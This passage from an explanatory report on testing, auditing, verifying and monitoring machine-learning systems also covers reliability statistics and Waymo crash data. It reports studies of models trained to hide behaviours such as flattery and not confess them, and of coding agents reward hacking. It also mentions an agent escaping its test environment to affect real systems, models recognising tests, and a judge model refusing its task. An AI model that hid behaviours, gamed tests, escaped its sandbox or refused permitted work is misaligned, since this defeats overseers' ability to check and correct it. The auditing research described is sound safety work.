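- Send the same purchase through one feed as €40 and through another as 4,000 cents. The fraud scores should be identical.
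- Raise the number of failed attempts on a card in the past hour from 0 to 20 and change nothing else. The fraud score should not fall.
- Take a hotel payment abroad and add a flight to that country, bought with the same card a month earlier. The fraud score should not rise.

Engineers can build these pairs from any payments, including yesterday's, for which few disputes have arrived yet. If 300 of 100,000 pairs break a rule, engineers can investigate each one.

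A filter that gave every payment the same score and blocked them all would pass all three tests, because the tests only compare outputs with each other. The relations that the tests check can also be wrong. A thief who has had a card's details for a month could buy a cheap flight as cover, and a filter that had correctly learned this pattern would fail the third test.

### Audits

An audit is a search for bad behaviour. For the payment filter, an auditor could run a program that keeps altering stolen-card purchases until the filter approves one. A language model can misbehave in many more ways, and researchers now often use other language models to search for them.

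Petri, a tool for this purpose, uses three models. The researcher describes a behaviour to look for, such as cheating on a programming task. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools in a conversation with the target, the model under audit. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. If the target misbehaves, people can read the transcript to see how. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the auditor may not have found a scenario that brings out the behaviour.

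In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much audits miss. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to confess to it. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when it used ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write varied texts for the tested model to continue outside the chat format, where a model may reveal things it hides in conversation.

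The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and its benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. It is unclear which kind of trained behaviour a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

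Different searches also find different behaviours. When the agent received summaries of Petri's conversations, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. It identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a hidden fault, and runs an audit that would find the fault 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault becomes

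0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) = 9.5%.

The audit has only halved the developer's doubt. Real audits also raise false alarms, but the success rates from *AuditBench* don't show how often, because every model in it had something to find.

An audit's result can depend on what the auditor knows, even when the target stays the same. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material before it tested coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. When the auditor received records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score for one pair of auditor and target rose from 1.7 to 6.1. When it received a real codebase as inspiration for its scenarios, the score for another pair fell from 4.8 to 1.3.

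Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract, without any records, produced most of the rise. The auditor had probably learned more about what kind of cheating to provoke than about the target. The rise also disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently, and neither the abstract nor the records had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied. A Petri score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer publishes everything the auditor received.

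Safeguards can also interfere with audits. Slater and colleagues had to exclude GPT-5.6 Sol's audits of harmful compliance from their analysis because OpenAI's safeguards had blocked many of the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk.

### Formal verification

Tests and audits cover only the inputs that somebody tries. In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a given range. It returns a proof or a counterexample, or reaches its time limit without an answer.

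The most common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the decision. Let f(x) be the network's decision for an input x made up of several numbers xᵢ. The network is locally robust at x, within a distance ε (epsilon), if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Suppose a tiny payment filter has two inputs, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the amount, x₁, and the number of recent failed attempts, x₂. It has two neurons:

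h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The fraud score is s = h₁ − h₂, and the filter blocks a payment if s is above 0.45. A payment with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 gives h₁ = 1.0, h₂ = 0.2 and s = 0.8, so the filter blocks it. The bank wants to know whether a thief could get the payment approved by changing each input by at most 0.1.

Interval bounds are the simplest way to find out. The program works out the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, and combines them into a range for the score. Here x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.5 throughout:

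| Range of x₁ | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Range of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

With the full range of x₁, the lower bound is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.45, so the program has proved nothing. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no payment has both. When the program splits the range in two, the lower bound in each half is 0.5. This is above the threshold, so the thief can't succeed. The true minimum is 0.6, and further splitting would bring the bound closer to it.

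The best current tools combine tighter bounds with this kind of splitting. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It settled all 186 problems about networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and all 18 about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the largest network in the competition. Some of those 18 problems allowed only a single pixel to change.

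The design of a network can matter more than its size. α,β-CROWN settled only 62% of the problems on vision transformers, which are related in design to language models, although these networks had only about 70,000 parameters. Llama 3.3 70B is about 500 times the size of the largest network in the competition. One set of problems involved language, but the tools verified only a small classifier, not the language model that converted sentences into numbers for it.

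Training a network so that its behaviour can be guaranteed can also lower its accuracy. One network trained to be easy to verify classified 84% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% against changes of 2/255 in each pixel value. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified 57% correctly, and the tool could certify 35%.

Verification tools have bugs too. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one incorrect result or invalid counterexample. The winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. The organisers often don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool settled more than 123. These claims counted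 as correct, although ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to write out proofs that other programs could check.

A proof covers only a property that somebody can write down. Nobody can express "fraudulent" as a formula over the inputs, and a bank that could wouldn't need a learned model. Local robustness can be written down, but it means only that the fraud filter gives the same answer for similar payments. If the filter wrongly blocks a traveller's payment, a proof of local robustness at that payment guarantees that it will wrongly block every similar one. Shaw warns engineers not to assume that a formal specification captures everything they care about.

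Some useful properties can be written down, such as the rule that additional failed attempts never lower the fraud score. The competition's second track had 50 problems about such one-directional rules, again for the collision-avoidance networks, and the best tools found a counterexample in all 50. A bank might well find that its filter breaks such a rule somewhere, and would then have to work out whether payments like the counterexample ever occur.

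### Staged release

In shadow running, the operator sends the new filter a copy of every live payment and records its output, but still acts only on the old filter's output. The operator can then measure the new filter's response times under real load and list the payments on which the two filters differ. If they differ on 0.05% of 100 million daily payments, the list grows by 50,000 a day, and staff can examine a sample.

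Shadow running is good at exposing crashes, late answers and misread data, but less good at showing which filter makes better decisions. Later disputes will usually show which filter was right about a payment that the old one approved and the new one would have blocked. But if the old filter blocked a payment that the new one would have approved, the operator won't find out which was right unless it lets some blocked payments through. Shadow running also doesn't show how thieves would adapt to the new filter, since they have no reason to adapt until it starts deciding which payments go through.

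The operator can then use the new filter for a small share of customers, perhaps 1% chosen at random, and compare them with another random 1% who stay with the old filter. A comparison with last month's figures would mix the effect of the filter with any change in fraud. Assigning whole customers is better than assigning single payments, because a customer who retries a blocked payment should be checked by the same filter. If the new filter wrongly blocks 0.2% of payments instead of 0.1%, the trial causes about 1,000 extra wrongful blocks a day, whereas a full release would cause 100,000.

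A new fraud filter that passes its trial has done no worse than the old one on whatever the operator measured during the trial. An operator who installs a new filter every night can test each one for only a few hours, which is long enough to catch a broken filter but not one that misses slightly more fraud.

If the new filter exceeds a limit set in advance, the operator rolls back to the old one. This requires keeping the old model and its data feeds in working order. Rollback doesn't undo harm already done. Shaw recounts how the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file in July 2024 that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. The company found the flaw and sent out a fix within hours, but people had to restart many of the machines by hand, and the disruption lasted for days. CrowdStrike had validated its last code release in February and treated the new file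 as data. If it had first sent the file to 1% of those machines, it could probably have limited the outage to about 85,000. Operators of machine-learning systems have the same reason to stage changes to data and settings as well as to models.

### Monitoring in use

A drift detector compares recent inputs with those from a reference period. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts both sets into the same groups and calculates

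PSI = Σ (rᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(rᵢ / qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of payments in group i during the reference period and rᵢ is the recent share. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. Suppose the share of payments from abroad doubles from 10% to 20%. The index is 0.1 × ln 2 + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08, so even this change wouldn't raise an alarm.

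Rare events are even harder to detect this way. If fraud doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of payments, the index would be only about 0.0007, even if all the fraudulent payments fell into a single group with no others. The absence of an alarm therefore shows that the overall mix of inputs has changed little, which is little evidence about fraud. An alarm doesn't show that decisions have become worse either, since a holiday season also changes the mix. Pan and colleagues also point out that items in a live stream depend on one another, so simple statistical tests that assume exchangeability can mislead.

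An agent's operator can also check each action before it takes effect, as Pan and colleagues recommend. The rules for these checks would list the permitted tools and targets, the forbidden actions, the actions that need a person's approval, and the conditions for stopping. Before the shop's refund agent sends money, for example, a separate program could confirm that the customer has passed the identity check, that the refund doesn't exceed the price, and that the shop hasn't already refunded the order.

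Every refund that goes out then meets the written rules but may still be wrong. If nobody wrote a rule about dates, a refund on day 20 would pass even if that was too late. The number of refunds the program stops is also worth watching. If it normally stops 5 a day and one morning stops 200, something about the agent or its customers has changed.

Some failures will get past all of this, so the operator needs a way to learn from them. Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), in which staff record each failure, find its cause, fix it and confirm that the fix worked. Pan and colleagues look for causes at four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the wider network and its governance. In their example, the year's security-test incidents, an agent found a route out of its test environment, continued past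 the intended boundary, and affected real systems without authorisation, all under weak oversight. Closing the route would fix only the first of these problems.

Developers who repair a fault should also add a new test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that the company modelled on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Incident reports alone can't provide a failure rate. Thirty wrong refunds would be alarming among 10,000 decisions but unremarkable among 10 million, so the operator has to record the total number of decisions too. The reports also include only failures that somebody noticed.

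### Unreliable judges

Many of these checks use one model to judge another. Slater and colleagues used three judge models from companies whose models were not otherwise in the study. The judges' agreement on behaviour was 0.63 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had first tried a single judge, Claude Sonnet 5, but it often refused the task.

Even a fairly good judge can badly distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain real misconduct, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 transcripts with misconduct and 495 without, so the measured rate is 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. An operator can correct for this if people check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged transcripts. The unflagged sample has to be large, because only ten of the 9,415 unflagged transcripts contain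 misconduct.

### Tests unlike real work

A model that does well on tests can do less well at a job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*: benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks, and many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people. Hong and colleagues therefore tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% each.

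*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

A high rank on such an index therefore doesn't show that a model can do a particular job to an employer's standard. The tasks came from one organisation, so models might do better or worse elsewhere. A shop choosing a refund agent would learn more by grading how each candidate handles a few hundred of the shop's past requests. The problem is smaller for a payment filter, because its held-out data are real payments.

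### Models that recognise tests

According to Slater and colleagues, evaluation awareness is a growing concern as models become more capable. A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently, so a good result might show only how the model behaves when it detects signs of a test.

Some researchers give auditors real code to make their scenarios more convincing. In Slater and colleagues' study, the judges rated most scenarios as fairly realistic even without real code, and seldom saw signs that the target suspected a test. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

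Bad results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models had correctly said that their surroundings were simulated, so their harmful actions may not show what they would do on a real network. Monitoring models in real use largely avoids this problem, but any harm they cause then affects real systems or people.

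### Methods and gaps

The methods differ in which of the gaps between purpose and behaviour they can reveal:

| Method | Purpose and specification | Specification and training objective | Training and behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Rarely | Yes, if the test measures more than the training score does | Only for cases like past ones |
| Metamorphic tests | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, for the stated relations |
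| Audits | Sometimes, by finding conduct that nobody thought to forbid | Sometimes | Yes, if the search reaches the right scenario |
| Formal verification | No | Sometimes, if training ignored the property | Yes, for every input in the stated range |
| Staged release | Yes, if users complain | Yes, if outcomes arrive in time | Yes, for common failures |
| Drift detectors | No | No | Only as a warning that inputs have changed |
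| Checks on actions | No | Sometimes, through a high refusal rate | Yes, for the written rules |
| Incident reports | Yes, after the harm | Yes, after the harm | Yes, after the harm |

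## How much evidence a high reliability claim needs

Many tests of a machine-learning system produce a count of trials and failures. If the refund agent handles 1,000 test requests and never pays before an identity check, the shop has evidence that this failure is rare, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. A short calculation gives the number of failure-free trials needed to support a given claim.

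### The zero-failure bound

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that a system exactly at the limit would produce it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p.

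For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this requires 2,995 trials without a failure, which the refund agent could complete in about seven hours at its normal workload. For a limit of 1 in 1 billion, it requires 3 billion. The payment filter makes that many decisions in 30 days, but the refund agent would need about 820 years. If one failure occurs, the number of trials required rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

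The 95% means that a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as the probability that the system is good enough. If a company tested 100 systems with failure rates exactly at the limit, about five would pass.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half of the failures, 3/p trials with no observed failure support an upper limit of 2p on the failure rate instead of p.

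### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to software on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. Their example was a failure probability of one in a billion over a 10-hour flight. Under the constant-rate model, the mean time to failure is then about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take 1,141,550 years on average to appear with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could often afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

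These times are for a test that ends at the first failure. That is the shortest test they considered, and its estimate would be very uncertain. Establishing the zero-failure bound would take three times as long, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

Systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 16 days. An emergency shutdown system might come close. But systems that receive few inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody also has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

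### Repairing and extrapolating

Engineers normally repair each fault they find while testing a program, and the failure rate falls. A reliability growth model fits a curve to that fall to predict the failure rate after the latest repair, which might seem to make most of the testing unnecessary.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divided the failure rate by about four. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows fewer than 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs, and the curve reaches that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

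The model saves some time, but engineers can't repair a fault before they find it, and the last faults are the rarest. The prediction also depends on the curve holding far beyond the data. The curve was uneven even within the data, where the program's fourth repair reduced the failure rate by only about a fifth. There is less reason to expect a smooth curve from a learned model, because retraining can introduce new mistakes while removing old ones.

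Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that anyone who quantifies risk must state the required dependability as a number and then show rigorously that the system attains it. Developers of the most critical software usually don't show this. The required level is often close to or beyond what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini considered plain testing, reliability growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice, and concluded that combining these raises the level engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough. Nobody may therefore be able to confirm that a system is as reliable as its makers say, even if it is.

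According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety-related software but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

A simple Bayesian calculation shows how slowly a failure-free record builds trust. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%.

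### Starting from partial confidence

Assessors usually have some opinion about a system's reliability before they test it. The standard Bayesian method expresses prior knowledge as a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, but hardly anyone could justify every detail of such a distribution. When the test produces few or no failures, those details can determine the result.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. Before the test, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the reliability claim the least support.

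If θ (theta) is the prior confidence in the goal, and n trials pass without failure, the confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

provided that p is larger than ε. The worst distribution has only two points. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest failure rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, where a system that breaks the claim has its best chance of passing the test by luck.

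Suppose the shop adds a guard to its refund agent, a simple program that blocks any payment without an identity check. The shop wants 95% confidence that such payments happen at most once in 100,000 refunds, and it starts out 90% confident that they happen at most once in a million. The prior odds are 9 to 1 and the target is 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Each clean refund multiplies them by about 1 + (p − ε), or 1.000009. The shop therefore needs

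n = ln 2.11 / 0.000009,

which is about 83,000 refunds, or just over eight days' work. The zero-failure bound would require 300,000. But if the shop started out only 10% confident, it would need about 571,000.

The result depends heavily on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for it, including simulation, formal checks on the safety components, and the history of similar systems. If 18 of 20 earlier guards, built and checked in the same way, had never let a bad payment through in years of use, the shop could start from 90% and reduce it for any doubts about those records. A guard is simple enough for this kind of argument, but the argument is much weaker for a learned model on its own, because nobody can yet prove that its design is correct.

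The method also cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however long the clean record, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the system is more reliable than that.

### What the record leaves out

A record of past decisions may show that a system failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a driverless car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

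Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can make a very large difference after one failure. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, fails once, and then has to regain the assessor's confidence. An assessor who ignores the type of failure would ask for roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who takes it into account would ask for about 10 trillion. If the second assessor had weaker prior knowledge, no number of correct decisions would be enough, because the assessor couldn't rule out that a good monitor would almost never make that type of mistake. If that were true, the single failure would be strong evidence that the monitor isn't good.

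These worst cases show that a method designed to be cautious can give too favourable an answer when the data are incomplete, though not that the monitor is probably unsafe. To fix this, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest confidence.

The type of failure can be hard to record, because when the monitor makes the car brake or a filter blocks a payment, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to simulate the missing outcome, so the result depends on the simulator.

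Salako and Muhammad also allowed for some doubt about whether decisions are independent. Worst-case confidence then rose at first as the clean record grew, but eventually fell towards zero. A very long clean run could mean that the monitor is good, or that conditions stayed easy throughout.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Driverless cars are a good test of these arguments because their makers have to report crashes and human drivers crash often enough to provide a comparison. The reliability target is also much lower than for aircraft. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. At 25 miles an hour, this is nearly 3,000 times the hourly failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example.

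*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure bound to that death rate. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Other claims in the report would take hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

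Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, has now covered almost that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's own safety data. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and with so many events, chance can't explain the difference.

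A smaller study by outside researchers supports the same conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The crash reports came from a federal database, but the mileage came from Waymo, because the government doesn't require companies to report it.

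### The human baseline

Both comparisons depend on which crashes are counted. Driverless-car companies had to report even slight contact for most of this period, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted 64 of the 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars. With all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate of police-reported crashes. Leaving out scrapes is clearly right, but the 68% figure depends on three people's judgement about which incidents to leave out.

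Waymo avoids some of this by concentrating on injuries and airbags, and it raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These choices matter a great deal in some cities:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | Teoh and colleagues: reportable crashes per million miles, Waymo and human |
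|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 and 1.95 (71% lower) | 1.10 and 4.63 (76% lower) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 (90% lower) | 1.56 and 2.40 (35% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 and 2.49 (65% lower) | 1.16 and 4.01 (71% lower) |
| Austin | 0.52 and 3.25 (84% lower) | 3.60 and 3.48 (3% higher) |

San Francisco has the largest reduction of the four in one column and the second-smallest in the other, partly because the columns measure different things. When Teoh and colleagues looked only at injury crashes there, Waymo's rate was 76% lower. But their human injury rate for San Francisco was 1.27 per million miles, while the human rate Waymo used was 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from the areas and roads that each baseline covers. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which may be unfair to taxis that work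 mainly in crowded streets. Waymo's weighting corrects for this but makes the result depend more on the company's model of where crashes happen.

The Austin result in the IIHS study is weak evidence because it is based on two crashes in roughly half a million miles. Waymo's later figure for Austin covers 21 million miles.

Some differences between the cars and human drivers remain in both studies. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car was empty, so fewer people could get hurt. This can't explain most of the benefit, because crashes in which any airbag went off were also 82% less common in Waymo's data. Both studies leave out motorways and cover cities with little snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo’s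 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems a fair summary.

### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, but it doesn't report deaths separately, so the total doesn't show how close the company is to passing. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

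The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles it covered. Human drivers in the same cities had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. By the zero-failure bound, 50 million miles without a fatal crash show only that the fleet's rate is below 0.06 per million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate.

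Waymo's larger dataset has about 3 crashes in the category "serious injury or worse", which includes deaths, where human drivers would have had 58. At most about three crashes were therefore fatal, apart from any cases still waiting for a police report. At the human rate in the IIHS study, there would be roughly six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, though the cities and years differ. Zero fatal crashes would be strong evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but three would be weaker evidence, because a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but it is indirect evidence.

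Conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the number of miles needed. Zhao and colleagues calculated that 69 million miles without a death would be enough for an assessor who began 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, while one who began 10% confident would need 476 million. Starting at 90% looks hard to defend for Waymo, because its injury crashes are only about 6 times rarer than those of human drivers, and its serious ones about 20 times rarer. But after one death, the assessor who began 90% confident would need 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely.

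### Why evidence expires

These calculations assume that one system drove all the miles under unchanged conditions. Waymo's total combines many software versions, and the company says that dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each version. The total is therefore good evidence about Waymo's service as a whole, but weaker evidence about the version now on the road. If a faulty release caused serious injuries as often as human drivers do, it would have about one serious crash in 5 million miles, which would hardly change the overall crash rate. Waymo relies on separate tests to approve each release.

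The problem is worse for a payment filter that a bank replaces every night. Suppose the bank wants 95% confidence that no more than one decision in 10 billion exposes a customer's card details. It needs 30 billion decisions without an exposure, which takes 300 days and 300 models. Each model makes 100 million decisions before the bank replaces it. If none of them exposes card details, the bank can be 95% confident only that the model's exposure rate is at most 3 in 100 million.

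Evidence from an old system can still count in part if there is reason to think the new system is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving a self-driving car would need after a change. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for their confident assessor, and the company then updates the software or moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the change did no harm, the car needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

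The last figure is more than twice the original 69 million because the first assessment began with 90% confidence that the system met the engineering goal, while the assessor of the new version starts with only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. If the company could directly justify 90% confidence that the new version meets the goal, it could start again and need only 69 million. A safety component that stays the same from version to version would help to justify that confidence.

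A change in conditions can have the same effect as a change in software. A car's record from summer driving provides limited evidence about how it will perform in winter. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in cities Waymo has not yet entered, or for other companies.

### Counts without exposure

The 479 disengagements that Pan and colleagues analysed show how misleading a count of failures can be without the mileage behind it:

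| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo but a rate seven times as high, because it had driven only about 100,000 miles, compared with Waymo's 2.7 million.

Even when the mileage is known, a disengagement rate is a poor measure of safety. Pan and colleagues note that a disengagement isn't a crash, and that the count misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. A company with cautious test drivers will have more disengagements than one whose drivers wait longer, even if the cars are equally good. Zhao and colleagues think a falling trend in disengagements is useful for planning tests, but they argue against basing safety decisions on it.

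Companies' crash rates still can't be compared when mileage data is missing. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 64 of Waymo's. Cruise didn't publish how many miles its cars had driven, so the researchers couldn't work out whether they crashed more often than Waymo's cars or human drivers.

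## When the required reliability cannot be shown

A lack of evidence can itself be a reason to keep machine learning out of a task. The argument has four premises:

1. The task requires a rate of dangerous failures below some limit, r.
2. Nobody can show, before use, that the learned component meets r.
3. Nothing else in the system limits the harm when the component fails.
4. It is wrong to use the component without showing that it meets r.

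If all four are true, nobody should use machine learning for the task until one of them stops being true. Suppose a railway wants a model to judge from camera images whether a stretch of track is clear, and allows one dangerous mistake in 100 million hours. The model might meet that limit, but the railway would have no way of knowing.

### How strict the limit should be

One objection to a fixed limit is that the people now doing the job may not meet it either. If human lookouts make a dangerous mistake once in a million hours and the model makes one in 10 million, a limit of one in 100 million rules out the model and leaves the job to people who make dangerous mistakes ten times as often. On this view, r should be the failure rate of whoever or whatever does the job today.

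A relative limit is sometimes stricter than an absolute one. Machines already do many safety tasks, and if the railway detects trains with electrical circuits that fail dangerously once in a billion hours, a model replacing those circuits would face a limit ten times stricter. People's mistakes are also less correlated than those of identical models, so a thousand copies of a model are more likely than a thousand lookouts to all make the same mistake on one foggy morning. This is a good reason not to replace all the lookouts at once, though it doesn't show that the model's average failure rate has to be lower than theirs.

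If an activity will continue anyway, its present failure rate is a sensible upper limit for r. A new activity has no present rate, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

### Evidence before use

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Its guidance on existing software includes a table, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, of the failure-free operation needed to qualify for each level. For functions that run continuously, the figures at 95% confidence are:

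| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 342 years |

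The number of hours for each band is 3/p, the zero-failure bound, where p is the strictest failure rate in that band. A company could therefore qualify a learned component for SIL 1, but not SIL 4, by testing alone.

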